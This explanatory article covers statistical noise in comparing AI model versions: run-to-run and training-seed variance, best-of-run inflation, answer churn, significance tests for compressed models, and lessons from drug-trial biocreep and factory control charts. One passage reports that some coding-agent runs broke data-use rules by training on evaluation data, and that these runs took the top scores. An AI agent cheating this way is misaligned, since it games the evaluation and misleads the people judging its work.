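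The calculation includes only run-to-run noise, so it applies only to accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks. A claim about software repairs in general must also allow for question-sampling noise. If that noise is a sixth as large as the run-to-run noise in a single-run comparison, as in Wang's two training runs, the smallest gain detectable with 36 runs per agent is 1.4 points. If it is half as large, as on MATH500, the smallest detectable gain is 3.1 points, and more runs would hardly reduce it.

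Single runs can also put systems in the wrong order. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, Potamitis and colleagues found that the best reasoning strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of comparisons between runs, and the best model beat its nearest rival in 88%.

The same team attributed only about 1% of the variation in individual question scores to differences between runs. Repeats can still matter, because that 1% covers only shifts that affect a run as a whole. If a model happens to get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, the change counts towards the roughly 25% of variation that the analysis left unexplained.

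### An upgrade smaller than the spread between runs

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested coding agents on a single task, improving a working program that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. They scored each finished program by its AUC on a million flights that the agents had never seen. The AUC is the probability that the program's model ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The original program scored 0.7148.

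One part of the study examined a planned upgrade from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3. Each of three agent programs made 52 runs with each model. After the researchers excluded runs that broke the rules on data use or produced programs that failed, 150 runs of the smaller model and 144 of the larger one remained.

The larger model averaged 0.7471 and the smaller one 0.7380. The gain of 0.0091 was 7.1 standard errors, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance. But it was only 0.87 of the standard deviation between identical runs, and the smaller model scored higher in 28% of comparisons between single runs of each model. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, so the gain is 0.87/1.41 = 0.62 of that standard deviation. A normal distribution then predicts that the smaller model will score higher 27% of the time. By the formula above, detecting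 the upgrade with 80% power takes about 21 runs of each model.

Almost all the noise came from differences in the programs the agents wrote, so a larger test would not have helped much. With a million flights, the standard error of one program's score was about 0.0005, roughly a twentieth of the spread between runs.

The 0.87 figure comes from one task and one dataset, and the upgrade was to a larger model in the same family rather than to a later version. The figure also depended on the agent program, since the gain was 0.0152 with one and about 0.006 with the other two. The two models were run a day apart on a hosted service, so changes by the provider may have contributed to the gain. However, a smaller comparison with overlapping runs found a similar gain of 0.0075.

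Both the test flights and the flights the agents used to check their progress came from 2006. When the researchers retrained the same programs and scored them on flights from 2007, the larger model's advantage fell to 0.0027, or 0.44 of the standard deviation between runs. Detecting a gain that small would take about 82 runs of each model.

### Training the same model again

All the repeats so far used finished models. Training a model again from the start produces a different model, because training begins with random weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and goes through the data in a random order. Developers control both with a number called the seed.

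*A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), a paper on neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty, extends the law of total variance to repeated training. It separates the variation that remains with a fixed set of weights from the variation between sets of weights. Error bars on a benchmark score include only the first, because all the answers come from one trained model. Adding questions or repeating them cannot show what the model would have scored if it had been trained again.

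Someone choosing between two released models can reasonably ignore training noise, because they will use those exact weights and will benefit from an advantage even if it came from a lucky training run. But a developer who claims that new data or a new training method caused the improvement needs to know how much the score would change if the model were retrained with another seed.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 small language models with a billion weights each. Ten differed only in their starting weights, and the other ten only in the order of their training data. They also tested checkpoints from single training runs. The last 30 checkpoints of a model that size had scores spanning 1.7 points on the science benchmark ARC Challenge.

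Benchmarks that fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more between training runs. Checkpoint fluctuation accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in noise from starting weights, and 86% of the differences in noise from data order. A developer can therefore get a rough idea of training noise from the checkpoints of a single run, without training the model again. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints also made small-model results better predictors of which of two datasets would produce a better large model. For the average score on 30 tasks, the share of correct predictions rose from 68.9% to 71.3%.

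In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report much larger variation. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The scores on a 1,000-question test were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, while the sampling error for a test of that size was ±3.4. Every difference they had previously found between datasets and training methods was smaller than 7.7 points. They calculated that confirming the largest doubtful difference, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 training runs per method, and that confirming a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40.

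With only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of 4.4 points is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7. The weakest run also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so part of its low score may reflect formatting rather than reasoning. One effect on accuracy did hold up under the team's checks, a 6.9-point difference between training methods, estimated from 15 separately trained models.

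Some differences are large enough to detect despite training noise. *ReScraper* (2026) reports five training runs of a small language model on each of two collections of web text. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and every run on the better collection outscored every run on the other. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra training stage with three seeds. All three showed large gains on two language benchmarks, but the effect on a grammar test was small and ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

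### Choosing the best run

A developer with several runs of a model can report the highest score. If the runs differ only by luck and follow a normal distribution, the best one will on average exceed the model's true average by these amounts:

| Runs to choose from | Excess in standard deviations | Excess if the standard deviation is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
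| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.1 |

If a developer compares the best of ten runs of a new version with the average of ten runs of the old one, the new version will appear 2.3 points better even if nothing has changed. That is more than a full step in the ten-step example. Taking the best of ten for both versions would cancel this excess on average, provided their scores vary equally from run to run.

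Choosing between checkpoints or training runs is different because some really are better than others. If real differences between ten training runs have a standard deviation of 1 point and testing adds noise of the same size, the scores will have a standard deviation of 1.41 points. The highest score will on average be 2.2 points above the mean, but only half of that lead is real, so it should shrink to about 1.1 points on a fresh test.

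To avoid the inflation, a developer can choose the winner on one set of data and score it on another. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this with the programs their agents wrote. Choosing the best of three attempts on one set of flights raised the median score on the separate million flights by 0.0081, almost as much as upgrading to the larger model did. On the 2007 flights, the benefit was 0.0022.

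Choosing by score alone also favours runs that cheat. In the main part of the study, ten of 312 runs broke the rules on data use, for example by training on flights reserved for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

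## Model updates compared answer by answer

A small net gain can hide many changes in both directions. In the ten-step example, a gain of 1.5 points came from about 66 questions gained and 59 lost. The share of questions whose results change is called churn.

### Two updates, question by question

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all small open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each model answered 2,000 questions ten times each at temperature 0.7. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, and were split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Llama's average score rose by 1.6 points to 38.6%, and Qwen's by 2.8 points to 47.7%.

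To decide which questions had really changed, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index (RCI) from clinical psychology. Therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score on a questionnaire has moved by more than measurement error. Cacioli applied it to each question, using the share of the ten answers that were right:

RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²), with SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

- p₁ and p₂ are the old and new versions' shares of right answers on the question.
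- SEM is a version's standard error of measurement.
- SD is the standard deviation of that version's shares across all questions.
- r is the reliability, estimated by splitting the ten answers into random halves and correlating the results.

A question counts as reliably changed if its RCI is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For Llama, the two SEMs were 0.058 and 0.062, which combine to 0.085, so the share had to move by at least 0.167. For Qwen, it had to move by at least 0.107. With ten answers, the share moves in steps of 0.1, so the smallest change that counted for either model was 0.2, or two answers out of ten.

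Cacioli gives the results for all questions and again without those on which both versions scored exactly 0% or 100%:

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 questions: improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Unchanged | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| Worsened | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Questions left after exclusions | 952 | 652 |
| Improved | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Unchanged | 37.9% | 14.1% |
| Worsened | 28.4% | 39.0% |

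The Llama figures are inconsistent. The percentages for all questions imply that 426 questions changed, but the percentages after exclusions imply 591, and excluding questions cannot increase the number that changed. The Qwen figures are consistent, with 306 questions improving and 254 worsening, a net gain of only 52.

The paper gives no standard errors for the net gains, but the average size of the changes implies standard errors of at most about 0.9 points for Llama and 1.0 for Qwen. The z values are therefore at least about 1.9 for Llama's gain and 2.7 for Qwen's. With one answer per question, Wang's rule would give Llama's gain a standard error of 1.1 points and a z of only 1.5.

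### How much of the churn is noise

The two-answer threshold is too lenient for questions of medium difficulty because the SEM is an average over all questions, including the many that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. If both model versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores out of ten will differ by two or more about half the time. Cacioli reports that adjusting the index for difficulty identified even more changes, and concludes that the unadjusted index is conservative, but this calculation suggests the opposite for medium questions.

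As a check, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted the apparent improvements and deteriorations. Llama's 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations both exceeded 229, the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts. Qwen's 306 improvements exceeded its 95th percentile of 299, but its 254 deteriorations did not, so chance could explain them.

However, this check seems to test only whether the changes lean in one direction. Randomly swapping the two versions' scores on each question would give almost exactly the same limits. A swap turns an improvement into a deterioration but leaves the number of changed questions the same. With Qwen's 560 changed questions, the number of deteriorations after swapping averages 280 and has a 95th percentile of 299. Because improvements outnumbered deteriorations, the deteriorations were bound to fall below 280, whether or not they were real. Llama's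 limit of 229 fits a total of 426 changed questions, so comparing it with counts that add up to 591 is invalid.

The size of the changes is better evidence that much of the churn was real. Among Llama's 426 reliably changed questions, the median change was five answers out of ten. If the update had no effect, a question with a 50% chance of being answered correctly would change by at least that much about 4% of the time, and easier or harder questions would do so less often. Noise should therefore produce at most about 40 changes that large among the 952 questions, but there were at least 213. Qwen's median change was nine answers out of ten, which noise would almost never produce.

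Regression toward the mean explains part of the pattern. Extreme scores are partly luck, so a second measurement tends to be closer to the average. Scores improved on 163 of the 454 questions where Llama 3 had scored 0% to 20% and worsened on none, while they worsened on 105 of the 187 where it had scored 80% to 100% and improved on none. The exclusions exaggerate this effect, because a question that Llama 3 always missed stayed in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 sometimes got it right.

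Cacioli argues that regression cannot explain everything, because it should affect all subjects alike. Llama 3.1 lost more questions than it gained in physics, while Qwen 3 did so in law. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether the old version's uncertainty could predict which correct answers would become wrong after an update. They compared lost questions with kept ones across five updates. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the old version had been less sure of the lost question in 74% to 84% of pairs. On the programming test HumanEval, the figure was 44% to 64%, where 50% is chance. The MMLU-Pro losses therefore came mostly from answers the old version was unsure of, as expected from regression, but the HumanEval losses mostly did not. The HumanEval figures are rough, since only 10 to 17 problems were lost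 in each update.

The exclusions removed 52% of the questions for Llama and 67% for Qwen, so the high churn in the lower half of the table applies only to questions near the limits of small models. Cacioli also compressed all four models to run on a single graphics card, and left open whether the largest models behave the same way.

### What a single answer misses

Cacioli also compared the Llama results with single answers at temperature 0. Those answers changed between right and wrong on 329 of 1,997 questions, but 83 of those questions (25%) weren't reliably changed according to the index. Single answers also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions classed as changed by the index. These percentages aren't exact error rates, because the index is also imperfect and the two methods used different temperatures. Cacioli recommends at least three answers per question.

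Guessing adds to the churn on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and guesses at random among four options on the rest, for an average score of 70%. If the same model is tested again with fresh guesses, on average 40% × 1/4 × 3/4 = 7.5% of the questions will go from right to wrong, and another 7.5% from wrong to right.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, subtract an estimate of these lucky changes. They multiply the share of questions guessed correctly before training by the share answered wrongly afterwards, which here gives 10% × 30% = 3%. This estimate is less than half of the true 7.5% because the formula treats the questions a model doesn't know before training as unrelated to those it doesn't know afterwards. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting across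 nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, and some of it may still be luck.

### A test on the answers that changed

Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its numbers with fewer bits. They then need to know whether the compressed copy is worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's 1947 test to check this. The test uses only the questions where the two versions' results differ.

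Suppose a model and its compressed copy answer 500 questions. Both are right on 300 and both are wrong on 180. Only the original is right on 15, and only the copy is right on 5, so the score falls from 63% to 61%. If compression had done no harm, each of the 20 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is 2.1%, which makes the loss significant at the 5% level. An analyst with only the two percentages would calculate a standard error of 3.1 points for the difference and a z of 0.65, which is not significant.

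The same 2-point loss is much weaker evidence if more answers changed. With 68 questions lost and 58 gained, the P value would be about 0.21.

The test is one-sided, meaning it can detect only losses, and its P value is half that of a two-sided test. It suits a company checking for damage, but the company has to choose it before seeing whether the score rose or fell.

### Combining several benchmarks

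A compressed model may lose a little on every benchmark or a lot on one. Kübler and colleagues use three methods to turn the results into an overall P value:

- The pooled test adds up the lost and gained questions from all benchmarks and runs a single coin-toss test. In simulations, it was the most sensitive method when every benchmark was affected.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the largest loss relative to its noise. It then simulates how large the worst loss would be by chance if nothing had changed. It works best when only one benchmark is affected.
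- Fisher's method tests each benchmark separately, then adds up −2 × ln(P) over all of them. If there is no real loss, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark. Its sensitivity was between that of the other two.

They flag a model if any of the three P values is below 0.05. This rule guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 15%, although the rate in their simulations was usually lower.

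The choice of statistical test made a large difference for one compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Its score fell by only 0.11 points across six benchmarks, and the pooled P value was 0.21. But on the science benchmark GPQA, it missed 17 questions that the original model had answered correctly and corrected 4 of the original's errors, which gave a max-drop P value of 0.014.

### Detecting a loss of 0.3 points

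The smallest overall loss that the paper highlights is 0.29 percentage points, for a version of Llama 3.3 70B that used 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for its attention calculations and the stored data they draw on. Across 20,282 questions from five benchmarks, this version got 453 wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 395 right that the original had missed. The P values were 0.025 for the pooled test, 0.046 for max-drop and 0.076 for Fisher's method.

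Kübler and colleagues write that their tests can confidently attribute losses of 0.3% to real degradation, but this result was marginal. Dividing the 5% threshold by three, to allow for the three tests, lowers it to 1.7%, and none of the P values is that low. A two-sided pooled test would have given a P value of 0.050. With a standard error of 0.14 points, the one-sided pooled test had a minimum detectable difference of about 0.36 points and would miss a true loss of 0.29 points more than a third of the time. Another compressed copy of the same model lost 0.20 points, which none of the three tests detected. A third lost 0.61 points, with a pooled P value of about 0.00001.

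The method raised no false alarms when the model was unchanged. The team reran Llama 3.1 8B with the same settings, with different software, on one processor instead of eight, and on older hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results changed, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Churn alone is a poor sign of damage. One compressed copy of the 8B model changed 8.7% of results, with 1,095 questions going from right to wrong and 1,106 from wrong to right. Another changed 9.0%, but its accuracy fell by 0.79 points, a clear decline.

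### Why compressed copies are easier to compare

By Miller's formula, the number of questions needed rises in proportion to churn. For a one-sided test with 80% power, detecting a 0.3-point loss takes roughly this many:

| Models compared | Churn | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, run twice with the same settings | 1.3% | 9,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with and without 8-bit attention | 4.2% | 29,000 |
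| Llama 3.1 8B, with and without 8-bit attention | 9.0% | 62,000 |
| Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 | 16% | 113,000 |
| Neighbouring versions in the ten-step example | 25% | 172,000 |

The churn figures come from different benchmarks, so the comparison is approximate.

A compressed copy has nearly the same weights as the original, so its answers change mostly where the original was close to choosing another. Separately trained models differ more, even if their training data is identical. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes four cases of retraining a model with 4 billion weights on the same data with a different seed. In each case, only one of the two models was right on between 90 and 144 of the exam questions, although their average accuracy agreed. A comparison of two releases includes this churn as well as any changes caused by real progress.

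Comparing closely related models helps less when answers are long, because one different word can change everything that follows. Using 8-bit attention changed 7.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's results on the standard MMLU-Pro test and 15.5% on a version in which the model writes out its answers.

Questions with the same result in both versions add nothing to the test, so Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out those whose result is unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times at temperature 0.3 and removed the MMLU-Pro questions whose result never varied. This nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the questions whose results changed under two kinds of compression. The shorter benchmark can detect damage with less computation, but its scores no longer measure accuracy on MMLU-Pro as a whole.

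### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Even a very large change in score can leave it unclear how capability changed. In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 by asking whether each of 500 numbers was prime (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*). Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which many people took as proof that the model was getting worse.

The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. It reported a test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, in which the March version almost always called a number prime and the June version almost always called it composite. The post concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had become less capable.

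Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test, and the fall was smaller, from 84.0% to 51.1%. A model that gave the same answer almost every time would get about the June score. The March score is harder to reconcile with the blog post, because a model that called nearly everything prime would also score about 50%. The choice of composites may explain part of the disagreement, since the blog post used only those with no factor below 30, which are harder to recognise as composite.

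The study's programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. With the extra text removed, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. On a medical exam, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, but 12.2% of the answers changed.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often answers changed without an update. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. The update clearly changed the model's behaviour, but an opinion survey has no right answers, so it can't show whether the model got better.

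Later updates have also produced large changes in behaviour. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version updates of models used to grade essays, including Claude, Nova and Llama models. The harshness of the grading shifted detectably in all five cases. Agreement between the models' grades and the reference scores also changed in four, rising in two and falling in two, although the researchers had expected only harshness to change.

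### A decline that the developer's tests missed

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool Claude Code that limited the length of the model's messages. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. When the company later tested the effect of individual instructions on a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

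Two earlier changes had also lowered quality. One reduced the default amount of reasoning, and the other contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests and took more than a week to find. Because the changes affected different users at different times, Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model weights had not changed.

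In 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can still succeed after an error that a user would notice.

Anthropic does not give the size or standard error of the evaluation that found the 3% drop, so the earlier tests may have missed it because they had too few questions or the wrong kind. If the drop was 3 points and the versions differed on 10% of questions, about 870 questions would have been enough to detect it with 80% power. But if the earlier tests contained few tasks where a length limit hurts performance, adding more of the same questions would not have helped.

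## Comparison with the last version or the first, in drug trials and factories

A developer who compares each update only with the previous version can approve a series of small losses that add up to a large one. Drug regulators and factory engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Their methods show how much the choice of reference affects whether such losses are detected.

### Non-inferiority trials

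When a drug already reduces deaths from a disease, researchers usually can't ethically give some patients a placebo, so they compare a new drug with the current one instead. A slightly weaker drug may still be worth having if it is easier to take or has fewer side effects. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes) describes a non-inferiority trial as a test of whether a new product is "not unacceptably worse" than one already in use.

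Before the trial, the researchers set a margin M, the largest loss they would accept. If d is the new drug's measured result minus the current drug's, the new drug passes when

d − 1.96 × SE > −M

where SE is the standard error of d. In other words, the whole 95% confidence interval has to lie above −M. An equivalence test also limits differences in the other direction, so the interval has to lie between −M and +M.

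Passing a non-inferiority test is different from failing to find a difference. Suppose the current drug cures 70% of patients, the new one cures 69%, and the non-inferiority margin is 2 points. With about 470 patients per group, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −6.9 to +4.9 points. The difference isn't significant, but the new drug fails the test because it could be almost 7 points worse. With about 26,000 patients per group, the interval runs from −1.8 to −0.2 points. The new drug is now significantly worse, but it passes because the whole interval is within the 2-point margin.

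The same test works for model updates. If two versions have the same true accuracy, but only one of them is right on a quarter of the questions, it takes about 4,900 questions to show with 80% power that the new version has lost less than 2 points. Detecting a 2-point gain takes as many.

A badly run trial can make a poor drug more likely to pass. As *Through the looking glass* explains, a trial that can't tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one will probably find no difference, which counts in favour of the new drug. In an example from *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, having 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment can raise the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

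### Biocreep

If each accepted drug becomes the reference for the next trial, the permitted losses add up, a problem statisticians call biocreep. After ten trials with a 2-point margin, the newest drug could be up to 20 points worse than the original reference, even though every drug passed its test.

A decline of the full 20 points is very unlikely, because a drug that is truly 2 points worse than its reference passes only 2.5% of the time. But in trials with 26,000 patients per group, a drug that is truly 1 point worse passes about 70% of the time. Ten such candidates in a row, each 1 point worse than the reference at the time, would lower the standard of treatment by about 7 points on average. If the first drug remained the reference, the decline would mostly stop after one acceptance, since the next candidate would be 2 points below the first drug.

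*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) used simulations to estimate how often the drift would happen. Each simulated sequence began with a placebo trial of a drug with a true hazard ratio of 1.5, which means that patients on placebo had the event the trial counted, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, each of a new drug whose effect varied at random around an average hazard ratio of 1.5, 1.36 or 1.17. Trials stopped after 100, 376 or 500 events, and each setting had 1,000 repetitions.

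To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half of the reference drug's benefit over placebo, after allowing for the uncertainty in both the new trial and the earlier estimates. If it passed and also had a higher estimated benefit than the reference, it became the next reference. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted a drug as ineffective if its true hazard ratio was 1.10 or less, and as harmful if it was below 1. These are the highest rates they found in any setting:

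| Simulated conditions | Sequences accepting an ineffective drug | Sequences accepting a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| The share falls, and new drugs' average effect follows the reference drug's | 23.3% | 18.8% |
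| As in the row above, but the test ignores uncertainty about the reference drug | 44.0% | 35.9% |

With constant effects, biocreep was rare. In one typical setting, the median true hazard ratio of the reference drug was still 1.50 after all ten trials, so the reference was about as likely to have improved as declined. The middle 90% of values by then ranged from 1.29 to 1.70.

Part of the reason is that the test was strict. If the first trial estimated the drug's benefit correctly, a new drug's observed performance had to be about 27% better than the reference's to pass in a 100-event trial, and about equal to it in a 500-event trial. A real trial of the lung cancer drug pemetrexed shows the same effect. The reference drug, docetaxel, had an estimated hazard ratio of 1.78, but the 95% interval ran from 1.14 to 2.86. Everson-Stewart and Emerson calculated that, given this uncertainty, pemetrexed's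 observed performance would have to be slightly better than docetaxel's to show that it kept half of docetaxel's benefit.

The drift became common when the drugs' effects changed between trials. A drug's benefit in an old placebo trial then overstates its benefit in the current trial, and the new drug is credited with beating placebo without being tested against it. Even in larger trials, with 500 events each, up to 10.2% of sequences accepted an ineffective drug when the share of patients who could benefit was falling.

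An error in the first trial also carried through the sequence. In one setting, 19 of the 1,000 sequences accepted an ineffective drug. The first drug's estimated hazard ratio averaged about 1.9 in those sequences and 1.7 in the others, although its true value was at most 1.5. The rates of biocreep barely changed when the simulated researchers chose as the reference whichever accepted drug gave an ineffective new drug the best chance of being accepted.

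One of regulators' remedies is to choose the margin carefully. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, US and European guidelines use the narrower of two margins, one that typically preserves at least half of the current drug's effect and one based on how much loss is clinically acceptable. But researchers may prefer a wide margin because it allows a smaller, cheaper trial. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* reports that trials of heart stents and valves often allowed relative margins above 1.5, and warns of biocreep if manufacturers test each generation only against the one before.

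Another remedy is to keep a link to the original evidence. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the reference drug's own placebo trials, not only on its result in a later comparison with another drug. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, recommends a reference drug with a large, precisely estimated benefit, ideally from several good trials. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has suggested including a placebo group where ethical. EMA's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* covers both "absolute efficacy", the benefit over an assumed placebo, and "relative efficacy", the comparison with the current drug.

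### Updates to medical software

Companies can update software far more often than they can replace a drug. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several rules for automatically approving updates to a diagnostic model. They judged each update by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update had to be better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

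In one simulation, the proposed updates gradually got worse. Each was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the approved model's final specificity; its sensitivity was almost the same.

| Reference for each update | Steadily worse proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
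|---|---|---|
| None (the first model stays in use) | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Last approved model | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| First model | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| All previously approved models | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the last approved model allowed biocreep. Comparing it with the first model prevented this, but once the software had improved, later versions could lose most of the gain and still be acceptable compared with the original. Requiring an update to pass against every earlier approved model avoided both problems. That rule also used a stricter significance threshold, which limited the expected number of bad approvals.

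The strict rule slowed progress. When every proposal was 4 points better than the model in use, specificity over the whole simulation averaged 75.3% under the strict rule and 77.0% when the last approved model was the reference. When the models' ranking kept changing over time, the strict rule did worse than never updating, with average specificity of 68.7% compared with 71.1%. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the earlier method's guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

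### Cumulative-sum charts

A factory has a more stable reference than a drug regulator because each product has a target, such as a weight or width. The simplest control chart, the Shewhart chart, typically raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard errors from the target. It detects large faults at once but can miss a small one for a long time, because it uses only one reading at a time.

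In 1954, E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge proposed adding the readings up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the rule for detecting an upward shift:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k), starting from C₀ = 0

- zₙ is the distance of reading n above the target, in standard errors.
- k is an allowance subtracted from every reading, usually half the shift that the engineers want to detect.
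- h is the alarm threshold. The chart raises an alarm when Cₙ exceeds h.

Without k and the reset to zero, random errors would accumulate and move the sum further from zero even if nothing were wrong. Subtracting k pulls the sum down while the process is on target, so only a run of high readings can push it up to h. A mirror-image chart detects downward shifts.

Bourazas works through 20 simulated readings with k = 0.25 and h = 5.597. The first ten readings come from a process that is on target, and a small upward shift begins at reading 11. The sum is at zero after reading 7 and then develops like this:

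| Reading | zₙ | Cₙ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| 11 | 2.09 | 3.40 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 4.14 |
| 13 | 2.90 | 6.79 |

At reading 13, the sum is 4.14 + 2.90 − 0.25 = 6.79, which is above the threshold. None of the 20 readings is more than three standard errors from the target, so the Shewhart chart never raises an alarm.

This alarm was unusually quick because the ten readings after the shift happened to average 1.38, although the true shift was only 0.45 standard errors. By Bourazas's formula, the average delay for this shift is about 22 readings. A chart that judged each reading on its own, with equally rare false alarms, would take about 60.

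Engineers choose h by weighing false alarms against delay. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, simulate a shift that begins at reading 500 and is too small to see in a plot of the readings. With a threshold of 2, the chart detects it after 60 readings. Lowering the threshold to 1 causes a false alarm at reading 112, long before anything has changed. (Their chart measures the sum in different units from Bourazas's.) For a shift of half a standard error and k = 0.25, Bourazas's thresholds and formula give these averages:

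| Threshold h | Readings until a false alarm | Readings needed to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4.418 | 100 | 15 |
| 5.597 | 200 | 19 |
| 7.267 | 500 | 26 |
| 8.585 | 1,000 | 31 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer only about doubles the delay. When false alarms are very rare, a shift half the size takes about four times as long to detect, because the shortest possible delay is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, according to a result that Xie and colleagues describe. Page found the method by intuition. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts that Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the method comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare.

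The chart depends on a fixed target. If engineers instead compared each reading with the one before it, a lasting shift would affect only the comparison between the last reading before the shift and the first reading after it.

### The algebra for model versions

Suppose a developer tests versions 0 to m once each on the same benchmark. The measured score of version i is Sᵢ = Tᵢ + eᵢ, where Tᵢ is its true score and eᵢ is the error. As in the ten-step example, the middle scores cancel in the sum of the adjacent differences:

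(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (Sₘ − Sₘ₋₁) = Sₘ − S₀ = (Tₘ − T₀) + (eₘ − e₀)

If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the standard error of the total is √2 × σ, however many steps there are.

The errors cancel this way only if the same score for each middle version is used in both of its comparisons. If the developer instead tests every pair afresh, with new questions and new runs, version 3 has one error in its comparison with version 2 and a different one in its comparison with version 4. The errors in the m differences are then independent, so their variances add and the standard error of the total is √m × √2 × σ.

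For ten gains of 1.5 points, each with a standard error of 2.24 points, the two designs give very different results:

| | One score per version | Every pair tested afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 15 points | 15 points |
| Standard error of the total | 2.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Expected z | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Steps needed for 80% power | 5 | 18 |

Fresh tests take many more versions to reveal the trend, but they eventually do, because the total gain grows in proportion to m and the noise only in proportion to √m.

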